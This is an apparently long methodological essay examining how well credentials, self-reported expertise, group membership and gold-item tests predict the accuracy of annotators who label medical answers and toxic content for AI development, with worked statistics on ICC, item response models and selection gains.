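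Relying on physicians to ask for help has the same weakness. Meyer and Singh (2016) point out that physicians' assessments of their own thinking determine whether they seek more information or help. In the 2013 experiment, more confident internists asked for fewer additional diagnostic tests. An annotator who is confidently wrong about a medical answer won't flag it for a specialist, so a developer needs another way to find some of the hard items, such as having two physicians label a sample and checking where they disagree.

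### Three psychiatrists and 360 AI answers

Many judgments about AI answers can't be checked against a later test result. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) studied such a case in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*. They wrote messages from imaginary users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and eating disorders, and collected 360 replies from four language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going through the rating scales together and practicing on other examples, then rated every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy, correctness and the severity of possible harm.

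The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. It splits the variation in the ratings into parts:

ICC = V(replies) / (V(replies) + V(annotators) + V(rest)).

V(replies) is the variance from real differences between the replies. V(annotators) comes from some annotators being stricter than others, and V(rest) covers everything else, such as one annotator disliking a particular reply that the others liked. A single rating depends only on the reply if the ICC is 1, and mostly on who gave it and on chance if the ICC is near 0.

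The eight ICCs ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. By the guidelines the researchers used, anything below 0.40 is poor. The lowest figure was for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", which covers how clearly a reply explains the chatbot's limits. The psychiatrists also disagreed more on some of the most dangerous topics. The average deviation between their ratings was about 0.60 points for replies about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for replies about ADHD.

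Averaging several annotators makes the result more stable. The reliability of an average of k annotators is

k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC).

For the boundaries factor, averaging the ratings of all three psychiatrists raises the ICC from 0.087 to only about 0.22. Reaching 0.75, which counts as excellent under the guidelines, would take 32 psychiatrists. For all factors pooled, where the ICC was 0.269, it would take nine. Few developers can pay for that many specialists to rate each reply.

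### Different clinical philosophies or a vague rubric?

Jafari and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different clinical frameworks. In interviews after the ratings, one psychiatrist reported always asking first whether a reply could hurt someone. A second cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and considered a safe but cold reply a failure. A third emphasized cultural context and the limits of what a chatbot can know about its user. Each could explain their ratings, and they differed in consistent ways. The first psychiatrist gave a higher rating than the third 52% of the time and a lower one 15% of the time.

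If this explanation is right, a developer could not have used the psychiatrists' credentials to predict their ratings, since all three were certified. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their clinical framework before they start and keeping ratings from different frameworks separate. This would be a new kind of self-report, but the researchers did not test whether a framework stated in advance predicts how a psychiatrist will rate. People may also describe their principles more consistently after the fact than they apply them.

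Three psychiatrists are too few to establish the explanation. Each framework had only one psychiatrist, so the study can't separate differences between frameworks from differences between individuals. The third psychiatrist may have been strict because of an interest in culture, or may have been a strict rater regardless. Each psychiatrist also rated each reply only once. Having them rate some replies again a month later would have shown whether part of the disagreement came from ordinary inconsistency.

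The rubric may have caused at least as much of the disagreement, for example on the boundaries factor. The third psychiatrist gave a high grade only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. The first was satisfied if it didn't claim to offer therapy and suggested professional help. As a result, the third gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that the first gave a 4. Jafari and colleagues call this a conflict of values, and it is one if the question is what chatbots ought to do. But a developer can write a rule on whether a reminder is required, and both psychiatrists could then apply it whatever they thought of it. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement on hate speech.

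Other details also suggest problems with the rubric. Ratings of the severity and the likelihood of harm correlated at 0.914, so the psychiatrists hardly distinguished two factors that the rubric treated as separate. The paper also describes the harm scales in two incompatible ways. In the methods section, 1 is the worst rating and 5 the best on every factor, but in the results section, higher harm ratings mean more potential harm. The third psychiatrist's average harm ratings were above 4.7. If the results section is right, this psychiatrist thought the replies very harmful, which fits a strict clinical philosophy. If the methods section is right, the psychiatrist thought them nearly harmless, and the philosophy looks less coherent.

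An ICC can also be low because the replies are too similar. Suppose V(annotators) and V(rest) total 0.5. If the replies differ little in quality, with a variance of 0.2, the ICC is 0.29. If the same psychiatrists rated both excellent and appalling replies, with a variance of 1.5, it would be 0.75. Modern chatbots rarely encourage suicide outright, so these psychiatrists were probably making fine distinctions among mostly acceptable replies. They might agree much better about which replies are dangerous than the ICCs indicate.

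Missing information is another cause of disagreement, and neither expertise nor a better rubric can fix it. The psychiatrists saw one message and one reply, without the person's age, history or living situation. One psychiatrist explained that the same reply might be perfect for one patient and harmful for another, and added, "I might imagine a different person than you do."

I think the frameworks are real, but the study doesn't show that they cause most of the disagreement.

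The interviews clearly show that the psychiatrists had different priorities, but a second panel with a more exact rubric would have to reproduce the pattern before a developer could treat it as true of psychiatry in general.

### Agreement among OpenAI's clinicians

In October 2025, OpenAI described changes to how ChatGPT responds in sensitive conversations. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers about serious mental health situations, and OpenAI reported that they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. By comparison, the first and third psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study gave the same rating 33% of the time.

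These percentages aren't directly comparable, because two people choosing between five ratings have more ways to differ than two people deciding whether an answer is acceptable. Chance could also explain much of the 71% to 77% agreement. If clinicians find 70% of answers acceptable, two of them will agree 58% of the time by chance, and agreement of 74% then corresponds to a kappa of about 0.38. So OpenAI's clinicians may have agreed only somewhat better than the three psychiatrists.

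HealthBench, OpenAI's May 2025 test of medical answers, splits each judgment into specific criteria, such as whether an answer tells the user to seek emergency care. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians, who wrote the criteria for 5,000 conversations, and a language model checks which ones an answer meets. OpenAI tested this grader, GPT-4.1, by comparing its decisions with physicians' decisions on a set of criteria that several physicians had endorsed. GPT-4.1 matched physicians' judgments better than the average physician did in five of the seven themes.

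The language model grader could hardly have outdone the average physician at predicting physicians' decisions if the physicians had nearly always agreed about whether an answer met a criterion. Asking a narrow question therefore leaves less room for different philosophies but doesn't remove disagreement. It also moves part of the judgment to an earlier stage, when somebody decides which criteria matter.

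### Tested crowds and medical images

On some narrow medical tasks, people without any credential can match experts. In a 2024 study, Duggan and colleagues used DiagnosUs, a phone app in which users compete to label medical images. Users labeled short lung ultrasound videos as having no B-lines, separate B-lines or merged B-lines. B-lines are bright vertical streaks that can indicate fluid.

The procedure relied on testing throughout:

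1. Six ultrasound experts labeled 393 videos, and their majority vote supplied the reference labels.
2. The app used 195 of these videos to train users and show them their mistakes.
3. Over eight days, 426 users gave 99,238 opinions on 2,384 videos.
4. The researchers kept opinions from users who had performed well and took a majority vote.
5. They compared the result with the experts' labels on the other 198 videos.

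The crowd's labels matched the reference labels 87.9% of the time, compared with 85.0% for individual experts, a difference that could be due to chance. But the experts had an advantage because each of them had helped create the reference labels. When the researchers compared each expert only with the majority of the other experts, the experts' average fell to 80.8%, while the crowd scored 87.4%.

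The comparison is between a group and an individual, so it doesn't show that a typical user was as good as an expert. A majority vote among several experts would probably have done better than either. About 70% of the test videos had no B-lines, so someone who always answered "no B-lines" would also have scored about 70%. About seven opinions from well-performing users were enough to get close to the best result, so if seven app users cost less than one specialist, the group is still the relevant comparison for a developer.

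A test could replace a credential in the ultrasound task because the video contained everything the annotator needed, users could learn the pattern from examples, and experts agreed well enough to supply reference labels. To judge a chatbot's answer about whether two drugs are safe together, an annotator must already know about the drugs or look them up, and practice on 195 such answers would teach little about the next pair. The psychiatrists didn't agree well enough to supply reference labels, so feedback based on their ratings would teach users to imitate whichever psychiatrist wrote the labels. Even in the ultrasound study, both the crowd and the experts had the most trouble with separate B-lines, where the visual difference is subtle.

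The app also depended on experts, because training its users and identifying which ones to trust required the 393 videos that experts had labeled.

### Credentials, specialties and stated confidence

A genuine medical credential is good evidence that someone has knowledge most people lack. That knowledge matters for judging a drug dose, but much less for identifying B-lines on a lung ultrasound after training. A credential doesn't show which of its holders are more accurate, and additional years of practice may not either. Among physicians who diagnosed emergency patients with vague complaints such as weakness, those with more clinical experience were slightly less accurate (r = −0.25).

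Accuracy in that test varied with specialty, so a stated specialty is more useful than a general claim of medical skill, and a developer can often check it. The results for specialists in child abuse and for physicians who felt comfortable with smallpox suggest that it is worth asking an even narrower question, provided the developer then tests the answer. But a specialty is a poor guide to how a person will use a vague scale, as the three psychiatrists showed.

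Stated confidence is most useful for comparing labels from the same physician. Fraundorf and colleagues cite an experiment by Eva and Regehr in which learners could skip test questions outside their knowledge, and tended to skip those they would have got wrong. So people with medical training can notice some of the gaps in what they know. The internists' harder cases were different, because a physician who has settled on a plausible but wrong diagnosis doesn't notice that anything is missing. A low confidence rating is therefore useful to a developer, but a high one on a difficult medical item is weak evidence that the label is right.

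## Is belonging to a group a form of expertise about content that targets it?

A developer who prefers gay or Black annotators for content about their own group is assuming that they learn something useful from living as members of it, because membership, unlike a medical license, doesn't show that someone has completed a course of study. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, researchers at Google made this assumption explicit by using annotators' identities and lived experiences "as a proxy for expertise".

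### Knowing more or objecting sooner

One view is that group members recognize harms that outsiders miss, such as a coded insult, so their labels are better evidence about the content. Another is that members and outsiders understand a comment equally well, but members object to it more readily or care about different things. In that case, members' labels are different but not more accurate, unless the developer has already chosen the group's judgment as the standard.

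Suppose annotators label 100 comments, of which 50 are hateful by some independent standard:

| Annotators | Hateful comments marked hateful | Harmless comments marked hateful | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | 30 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 70% |
| Members who know more | 40 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 85% |
| Members who object sooner | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 70% |

Members would mark more comments as hateful than outsiders under either view, so that finding alone can't show which view is right. Knowledge should make members more likely to mark some comments as hateful and less likely to mark others, because someone who recognizes coded insults will probably also recognize when group members are using a slur affectionately.

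Researchers could separate the two views in at least three ways. They could score members and outsiders against reference labels that don't depend on anyone's reaction, such as the documented meaning of a coded term. They could explain coded terms to outsiders and see whether their labels move toward those of members. Or they could ask both groups to predict how members will react. Most studies only compare different groups' labels.

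### Three pools and 25,500 comments

For *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, a vendor sorted US annotators aged 18 to 35 into three pools by self-reported identity: African American, LGBTQ, or neither (the control pool). All had scored at least 75% on a screening test, which left out ambiguous examples about the two groups. Five annotators from each pool then labeled each of 25,500 news comments. A third of the comments mentioned Black people, a third LGBTQ people, and a third neither.

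The table shows each pool's odds of applying a label divided by the control pool's odds, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. Odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.

| Label | African American pool | LGBTQ pool |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 1.01 (not significant) | 1.04 |
| Identity attack | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| Insult | 0.94 | 1.08 |
| Profanity | 1.05 | 1.04 |
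| Threat | 1.40 | 1.22 |

Most of these differences are tiny. If the control pool labeled 20% of comments as identity attacks, the LGBTQ pool would label about 22% that way. With 382,500 sets of ratings, even differences this small are statistically significant. But the ratios cover all the comments, and only a third were about any one group. If a pool differed from the control pool only on comments about its own group, the difference on those comments could be about three times as large.

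Disagreements can also cancel out in the averages. On about 12% of comments, the average toxicity rating of each identity pool differed from the control pool's by at least one point on the four-point scale, in both directions. One comment sarcastically suggested that an attacker wasn't brown enough for people to call him a terrorist. All five control annotators found it toxic, and none of the five African American annotators did. Another pointed out that a news story hadn't mentioned that a killer was black and his victims white. None of the control annotators found that toxic, but all five African American annotators did. This is what you would expect if the African American annotators understood the comments better, since the first mocks racism and the second insinuates it.

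However, the researchers picked these examples from the 100 comments with the largest differences, and chance produces some large differences too. If individual ratings of a contentious comment had a standard deviation of one point, the average ratings of two pools of five people from the same population would differ by a point or more over 10% of the time. If a tenth of the 25,500 comments divided annotators evenly, chance would produce about five complete reversals like the two above. A second control pool would have shown how much of the disagreement was due to chance.

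The researchers also reported that 71% of the comments with large disagreements mentioned identities, compared with about 49% of those with none. They concluded that identity pools are especially valuable for such comments. But two-thirds of all the comments mentioned one of the two groups, so 71% is only slightly above what random selection would give.

Next, they trained a classifier on each pool's labels and tested all three on the same data. The results are AUCs, which here means the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

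| Test set | Control | African American | LGBTQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic comments | 0.973 | 0.972 | 0.987 |
| HateCheck (a hate speech test) | 0.746 | 0.709 | 0.792 |
| Civil Comments (news comments) | 0.903 | 0.914 | 0.869 |

AUC depends on how a classifier ranks comments, so training on labels from people who just have a lower threshold for objecting shouldn't raise it much. The LGBTQ pool's advantage on the first two tests is therefore some evidence of better knowledge. But that pool's classifier did worst on the third test, while the African American pool's did best there and worst on the other two. The reference labels also came from annotators who weren't selected by identity, so a pool that noticed harms those annotators missed would have scored lower as a result.

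The LGBTQ pool's classifier was also better than the control pool's at scoring harmless comments containing "queer" or "homosexual" below toxic comments without those words. That would make sense if the pool knew more about such language. But both identity pools' classifiers also improved on comments containing "muslim", and the researchers hadn't chosen either pool for knowledge of Muslims. Something other than group knowledge may therefore explain part of the gain.

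### Separating the comment from the annotator

In most datasets, different people label different comments, so a high rating may mean either that the comment is hateful or that the annotator is easily offended. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, used a statistical model from educational testing to separate the two. About 10,000 annotators had each labeled some of the 50,000 comments in their dataset by answering ten questions per comment, such as how insulting it was and whether it supported violence.

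The model predicts which of two neighboring ratings an annotator will choose:

log(probability of the higher rating / probability of the lower rating) = θ − δ − α − τ.

Here θ is how hateful the comment is, and δ is how hard it is to get a high rating on the question. High ratings are harder to get for genocide than for insult. The annotator's threshold, called severity, is α, and annotators with a higher threshold give fewer high ratings. The last term, τ, reflects how rarely people choose that point on the scale.

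Suppose a comment has a θ of 1, and δ and τ are both 0. Leila, whose threshold is 0, chooses the higher rating with odds of e¹, or about 2.7 to 1, which is a probability of 73%. Sam has a threshold of 1, so his probability is 50%. Nobody knows these values in advance, but the model can estimate them from overlapping work:

1. Leila and Sam rate the same comments, and Leila's ratings are higher. The comments are identical, so the model attributes the difference to their thresholds.
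2. Leila rates one comment higher than another. Her threshold is the same for both, so the model attributes this difference to the comments.
3. Sam shares no comments with Nils, but both share some with Leila. The model can therefore put all three on one scale.
4. A program looks for the values of θ, δ, α and τ that together make all the actual ratings most probable.

To test for own-group effects, Sachdeva and colleagues fitted the model separately to comments targeting Black people and comments targeting white people, keeping the difficulty values fixed. This gave two thresholds for each of 4,276 annotators who had rated both kinds. An annotator's "lean" is their threshold for comments targeting white people minus their threshold for comments targeting Black people. A positive lean means the annotator gives higher ratings to comments targeting Black people than to equally hateful comments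 targeting white people.

The median lean was 0.35 for Black annotators and −0.03 for white annotators. A lean of 0.35 multiplies the odds of a higher rating by e^0.35, or 1.42. An annotator with that lean and a 50% chance of choosing the higher rating for a comment about white people would have a 59% chance for an equally hateful comment about Black people. Leans varied widely within both groups, so many Black annotators were more likely to give the higher rating to comments about white people. In a version of the model covering eight racial groups, white, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern annotators were all significantly more sensitive to comments about their own group, but Latinx annotators weren't.

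This is good evidence of an own-group difference, but it doesn't show that members are more accurate. The model estimates how hateful a comment is from the annotators' ratings. If eight out of ten annotators miss a coded insult, the comment gets a low θ, and the two who caught it look unusually sensitive. Two annotators who misread a harmless comment as hateful would look just as sensitive. Sachdeva and colleagues avoided calling the differences "bias" because there was no true label to compare the ratings with.

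Other details of their results suggest that viewpoint explains at least part of the difference. Liberals were more sensitive than conservatives to comments about Black people, and being liberal doesn't give anyone the experience of being Black. Black annotators also agreed with each other only about as much as white annotators did, and they should have agreed more if membership had taught them all the same things. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of election-related posts, also found that politics was related to hate speech labels, but only weakly (Cramér's V was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1).

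### How much variation membership explains

DICES is a dataset of 1,340 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Between 60 and 104 annotators in the United States and India judged each conversation, which is enough to compare groups directly. *Intersectionality in AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2024) describes a conversation in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when they return. Seventy percent of the Black annotators marked the reply unsafe, compared with 36% of the white annotators.

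That difference could come from knowledge or from viewpoint. Most American adults know what lynching was, so Black annotators may have taken the reference more seriously rather than understood it better. The sample was also small, with 23 Black and 25 white annotators, so the gap of 34 percentage points is uncertain by plus or minus about 27 points.

Homan and colleagues found that safety ratings varied with combinations of race and gender. South Asian women marked more replies unsafe than white annotators did, and East Asian women marked fewer. But South Asian women may have lacked cultural context for some of the conversations on which they differed most from everyone else. Most of the South Asian annotators lived in India, while the conversations often drew on American references. Marking more content as unsafe can therefore be a sign of knowing less about it.

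The way DICES combines answers probably exaggerates differences in annotators' thresholds. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the analysis, reports that a reply counted as unsafe for an annotator who answered "unsafe" to any of the 16 to 25 questions about it. With 20 questions, an annotator with an independent 2% chance of answering "unsafe" to each would mark 33% of replies unsafe overall, and one with a 3% chance would mark 46%.

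Across whole datasets, demographic traits explain little of the variation in how annotators label the same item. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), no single trait, such as race or age, explained more than 1.7% of this variation in DICES or 6.2% in D3CODE, a dataset with annotators from many countries. Annotators agreed with each other 63% to 71% of the time overall, and the rates for pairs from the same demographic group and pairs from different groups never differed by more than 3.1 percentage points.

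These averages can be low even if groups differ greatly on a few items. If DICES had only Black and white annotators, in equal numbers, race would explain about 12% of the variation in labels for the lynching conversation. If one conversation in ten divided them that sharply and the rest didn't divide them at all, race would explain only about 1% on average. A developer therefore can't conclude from the overall figure that group membership is irrelevant to labeling content about a particular group.

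In sexism labeling, all the content concerns one group. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) analyzed labels for 6,920 English and Spanish tweets, each from six annotators. Women's odds of calling a tweet sexist were 1.06 times men's, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. So women didn't have a noticeably lower threshold, but they could still have identified sexist tweets more accurately.

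Mohammadi and colleagues attribute 8% of the variance in labels to demographics, but their model doesn't support this. The 8% is what remains after subtracting the variation between tweets, annotators and languages. Models of this kind assume a fixed amount of random noise, which accounts for the entire remainder.

### A race effect that disappeared

Representative samples don't prevent statistical mistakes about groups. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens introduced POPQUORN, a dataset for which 262 annotators rated the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments from 1 to 5. The annotators matched the US population by sex, age and race. Black annotators rated the same comments about 0.29 points higher on average than white annotators did, and Pei and Jurgens found that their ratings were significantly higher than those of every other racial group.

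*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) reanalyzed the data and, unlike the original analysis, accounted for how high or low each annotator typically rated. No demographic trait then had a clear effect by itself. The reason is that each person rated 50 comments. Without that adjustment, if a few Black annotators happen to be strict, their hundreds of high ratings look like independent evidence about Black people in general.

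The correction can be large. When each person gives m ratings, the margin of error grows by a factor of about √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where ρ is the share of the variation that comes from stable differences between people. With 50 ratings each and a ρ of 0.2, the factor is about 3.3. The difference Pei and Jurgens found between Black and Asian annotators was 4.1 standard errors from zero. After this correction, it would be only about 1.3, which chance could easily produce.

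Pei and Jurgens also found that white annotators' average ratings correlated at 0.66 with the comments' original scores from an earlier project, while Black annotators' averages correlated at about 0.4. They suggested that the original annotators were probably white. But a representative sample contains many more white people, so the white annotators' averages were less noisy. If a typical comment had six ratings from white annotators and one from a Black annotator, and a single rating had a reliability of 0.29 (the dataset's overall agreement), the difference in noise alone would reduce a correlation of 0.66 to about 0.42.

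Maurer and colleagues also found no clear effect of any single trait in the corpus that Sachdeva and colleagues had used. This doesn't contradict the own-group result, because Sachdeva and colleagues studied how ratings differed when an annotator's race matched a comment's target, not whether Black annotators gave higher ratings in general. Maurer and colleagues' method also shrinks uncertain effects toward zero, so it can miss small real ones. When they fitted the same model to two similar halves of the D3CODE annotators, only about half the effects appeared in both. A developer who finds that one pool of gay annotators is stricter about some kind of comment should therefore check a second pool before relying on that finding.

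### Steady averages and unpredictable people

A group can differ reliably from outsiders even when membership says almost nothing about individuals. Wang and colleagues explain this by splitting each label into three parts:

individual label = overall baseline for the item + shift for the person's demographic profile + personal remainder.

If people's remainders are independent, averaging over n people divides the variance of the remainder by n but leaves the group's shift unchanged, so the shift becomes visible in large groups.

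Suppose 50% of a group's members and 40% of outsiders would call a comment hateful, and a pool contains equal numbers of each. Someone who has to guess each person's label without knowing who is a member should always guess "not hateful", and will be right 55% of the time. Knowing who is a member doesn't help. The best guess for outsiders is right 60% of the time and any guess for members is right 50% of the time, which again averages 55%. Membership explains 1% of the variation in labels. But the difference between the groups becomes clear when many people label the comment:

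| People sampled from each group | Chance that members call the comment hateful more often (ties count half) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 62% |
| 25 | 76% |
| 100 | 92% |

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments with language models. Telling the models an annotator's demographic profile did not help them predict that person's label, and balanced accuracy stayed at about 59%. It slightly improved their predictions of each group's average, raising the correlation with the real averages from 0.27 to 0.30.

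One in-group annotator is a poor substitute for a survey of the group. Even if the developer treats the group's majority view as correct, members aren't always more accurate than outsiders. Suppose 70% of members and 60% of outsiders would call a comment hateful. The correct label is "hateful", and a random member is more likely to give it. For a milder comment, the figures might be 40% and 30%. Most members don't consider it hateful, so the correct label is "not hateful", which a random outsider gives 70% of the time and a random member 60%. If members are slightly more sensitive to every comment, they match their group's majority more often than outsiders do on the worst comments and less often on the mild ones.

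### Predicting what another group finds offensive

Asking people to predict a group's reaction separates their knowledge of the group from their own reaction. A straight annotator might find a joke harmless but correctly predict that most gay readers won't. Researchers can then score the prediction against the ratings of people in the group.

Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023), in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, did this with political groups. They collected 2,310 YouTube comments on American cable news videos and had about 20 people label each one, including at least six Democrats, six Republicans and six independents. Each person said whether they found the comment offensive and predicted whether people with other political affiliations would. For example, Republicans were offended by a comment that Donald Trump belonged in prison and expected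 independents to be offended too, but the independents weren't.

The researchers concluded that people couldn't predict how those with different politics would respond, and that Republicans were the worst at it. Part of the failure may come from the reference labels, which were each based on only six people. If 60% of all Republicans would find a comment offensive, a majority of six random Republicans will say so only 54% of the time. Even someone who knew what most Republicans think would be marked wrong on many such comments.

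The result suggests that outsiders' guesses about how a group would label content can't easily replace the group's own labels. It doesn't show that members would guess better, because people predicted only the reactions of groups they didn't belong to. It may also not apply to groups defined by race or sexuality, since political opponents have reasons to misjudge each other that those groups may not have.

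A version for identity groups could have gay and straight annotators predict what share of gay readers would find each comment offensive, then compare their predictions with the ratings of a large separate sample of gay readers. If gay annotators predicted better, that would be direct evidence of knowledge. If both groups predicted equally well but labeled the comments differently themselves, their labels would differ because of viewpoint. Gay annotators might also predict badly because they assume that all gay readers share their opinion.

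### Membership, harassment and knowledge of a community

"I'm gay", "People have harassed me for being gay" and "I know how people in the drag scene talk" are different self-reports, and any one can be true without the others. A gay man may never have experienced online abuse, and a straight moderator may have read thousands of anti-gay posts.

Group membership and exposure to abuse can be linked to opposite labeling tendencies. Homan and colleagues' 2023 paper describes a study by Deepak Kumar and others in which 17,280 people labeled social media posts. LGBTQ annotators were more likely than others to call a post toxic, but people who often saw others being targeted were less likely to. Frequent witnesses may have become used to abuse, or they may have learned to tell serious attacks from rough banter. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it compared how often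 people called posts toxic, not whether they were right.

Maurer and colleagues reanalyzed about 16% of Kumar's data and found that having been targeted oneself, as distinct from seeing others targeted, had no consistent effect on its own. It mattered only in combination with people's opinions about whether technology is good for society. A developer who asks annotators whether they have been harassed may therefore learn little about how they label, and even less about their accuracy.

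Knowledge of a community is closest to what developers usually mean by expertise. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* cites research in which Google's toxicity classifier was more likely to give high toxicity scores to harmless tweets by drag queens than to tweets by white supremacists. Someone who knows how drag queens joke with each other could correct those scores, but asking annotators about their sexual orientation isn't a reliable way to find such a person. The paper's researchers likewise relied on identity, recruiting people who identified as African American partly because the pool would probably include speakers of African American English. They could have asked annotators whether they spoke it and then tested them on a few dozen comments whose authors had explained what they meant.

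## What predicts accuracy better, and how much does better selection gain?

Developers can also judge annotators by the labels they produce. They can test annotators on gold items, which have known answers, or check a platform's records of how often earlier customers accepted an annotator's work. When the correct answers are unknown, developers can measure how often annotators agree with each other, or fit a statistical model that estimates the annotators' skill and the true labels together. Even a short gold test usually predicts accuracy much better than a self-rating, but the benefit depends on how widely annotators differ in accuracy.

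### Twenty gold items against one self-rating

Suppose candidates' true accuracy averages 80%, with a standard deviation (the "spread") of 8 percentage points. The developer scores each candidate on 20 gold items. Scores vary partly because candidates differ in skill, which contributes a variance of 0.08² = 0.0064, and partly because of luck. For a candidate with accuracy p, luck contributes p(1 − p)/20. The average of p(1 − p) across candidates is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.0064 = 0.1536, so luck contributes about 0.0077. The correlation between test scores and true accuracy is the square root of skill's share of the variance:

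validity = √(0.0064 / (0.0064 + 0.0077)) = 0.67.

If the developer hires the top fifth of candidates, those people will average 1.40 standard deviations above the mean on whatever the developer used to rank them. Their advantage in true accuracy is

gain = validity × 1.40 × spread.

Hiring annotators by self-ratings, at the typical validity of 0.29, raises their average accuracy by about 3 points, from 80% to 83%. Hiring them by the test raises it by about 7.5 points, to 87.5%.

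Another way to compare the two is to find the test length n that has the same validity r as a self-rating. Solving the first equation for n gives

n = r² / (1 − r²) × 0.1536 / 0.0064.

For r = 0.29, n is 2.2. If we correct the 0.29 for noise in the skill tests, which raises it to about 0.32, n is 2.7. A self-rating is therefore worth two or three gold items. The answer changes a lot with the spread:

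| True spread (points) | Gain from self-rating (points) | Validity of 20-item test | Gain from 20-item test (points) | Gold items a self-rating is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.41 | 2.3 | 9 |
| 8 | 3.2 | 0.67 | 7.5 | 2 |
| 12 | 4.9 | 0.81 | 13.7 | 1 |

Self-ratings compare best with tests when annotators differ little in accuracy, which is also when selecting among them helps least. On very easy material, where accuracy averages 95% with a spread of 1 point, a self-rating predicts accuracy as well as a test of about 44 gold items, but selecting annotators by self-rating raises accuracy by only 0.4 points.

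These figures assume that skill and self-ratings follow bell curves, that the gold items are as hard as the ordinary ones, and that everyone the developer chooses accepts the job. The bell curve fits poorly in the last row, where it would put about 5% of candidates above 100% accuracy. The figures also assume that self-ratings keep their validity of 0.29 when a job depends on them, which is optimistic.

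Testing candidates costs more than asking about their expertise. Hiring one candidate in five takes 100 gold answers per hire, though that is a small expense if each hire then labels thousands of items. Instead of selecting better annotators, a developer can buy more labels per item. A majority vote of three unselected annotators with 80% accuracy and independent errors is right 89.6% of the time, slightly better than one annotator chosen by the test. A developer can also do both. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* found that choosing people by screening tests gave modest gains on a real-world task, and that averaging several people's judgments increased those gains.

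### How much do annotators really differ?

Published accuracy scores contain luck as well as skill, so their spread is too wide. A developer can remove the luck. If scores on an n-item test have an average m and a variance s², the true variance is approximately

(n × s² − m(1 − m)) / (n − 1).

In the example above, raw scores would have a standard deviation of about 12 points, of which the formula recovers the true 8.

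Hasan, Duhaime and Trueblood (2024), in *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation*, report a real case with a far larger spread in accuracy. On DiagnosUs, the app from the lung ultrasound study, 315 people sorted pictures of skin lesions into seven types. Three-quarters of the pictures were gold items, which users could identify only from the feedback they got afterward. Average accuracy on the gold items was 42%, and the middle half of users scored between 28% and 57%. If the scores follow a bell curve, that range implies a standard deviation of about 21 points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 10 points among people who labeled only 25 gold items, as the less active users did. If chance affected everyone's score that much, the true standard deviation would still be about 19 points, and a self-rating would be worth about half a gold item.

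This is probably near the upper end, because anyone could join and the users ranged from attending physicians to people without medical experience. Users who labeled more pictures were also more accurate, either because practice helped or because people who did badly gave up. Moderators who have all passed the same training should differ much less in accuracy.

Simulations can overstate how well short tests work by assuming that annotators differ widely in accuracy. *Cheaper and Better* (2015) selected simulated annotators by testing each on ten gold items. Their accuracies averaged 53% with a standard deviation of 22 points, which gives a ten-item test a validity of about 0.84. If the average were 80% and the standard deviation 8 points, the same test would have a validity of 0.54.

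### Gold items and their weaknesses

*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of gold items should be the square root of the number of labels an annotator provides. Someone who labels 400 comments would get 20 gold items.

A cutoff on such a short test misclassifies many candidates. If the developer requires 16 correct answers out of 20, a candidate whose true accuracy is 85% fails 17% of the time, and one whose true accuracy is 75% passes 41% of the time. *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014) warns that dismissing many good annotators on weak evidence can give a developer a bad reputation and make recruiting harder. It recommends being reasonably confident that someone's ability is low before dismissing them.

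Some developers are far stricter. *RiskCueBench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems notice early signs of danger in videos, had candidates label 50 videos and required more than 98% agreement with experts on the categories. With one category per video, a single mistake would disqualify a candidate. Someone with 95% accuracy would pass only 8% of the time, and someone with 99% accuracy 61% of the time. *RiskCueBench* ended up with seven annotators. Such a test keeps out nearly all mediocre candidates, but it also rejects many excellent ones and leaves a team with very similar judgment.

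Selecting annotators whose judgment is similar to the developer's is a problem if the developer's gold labels are wrong. Suppose the developer missed the coded insults in three of the 20 gold comments and labeled them harmless. An expert who labels 95% of all comments correctly will match about 16.3 gold labels on average. A candidate who labels 85% of the other 17 comments correctly and misses the coded insults nine times out of ten will match about 17.2. The candidate will rank above the expert, despite a true accuracy of only 74% on these comments. Adding more gold items from the same developer would make the wrong ranking more certain.

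Testing skill by type of content takes many more items. *Crowdsourcing with Fairness, Diversity and Budget Constraints* (2018) defines a type by both the correct label and the group that the content concerns, and every annotator answers gold items of each type. Two labels and five groups make ten types, so a test with 20 items per type has 200 items. The developer also needs reliable reference labels for content about every group. With only two items per type, the scores would mostly reflect luck.

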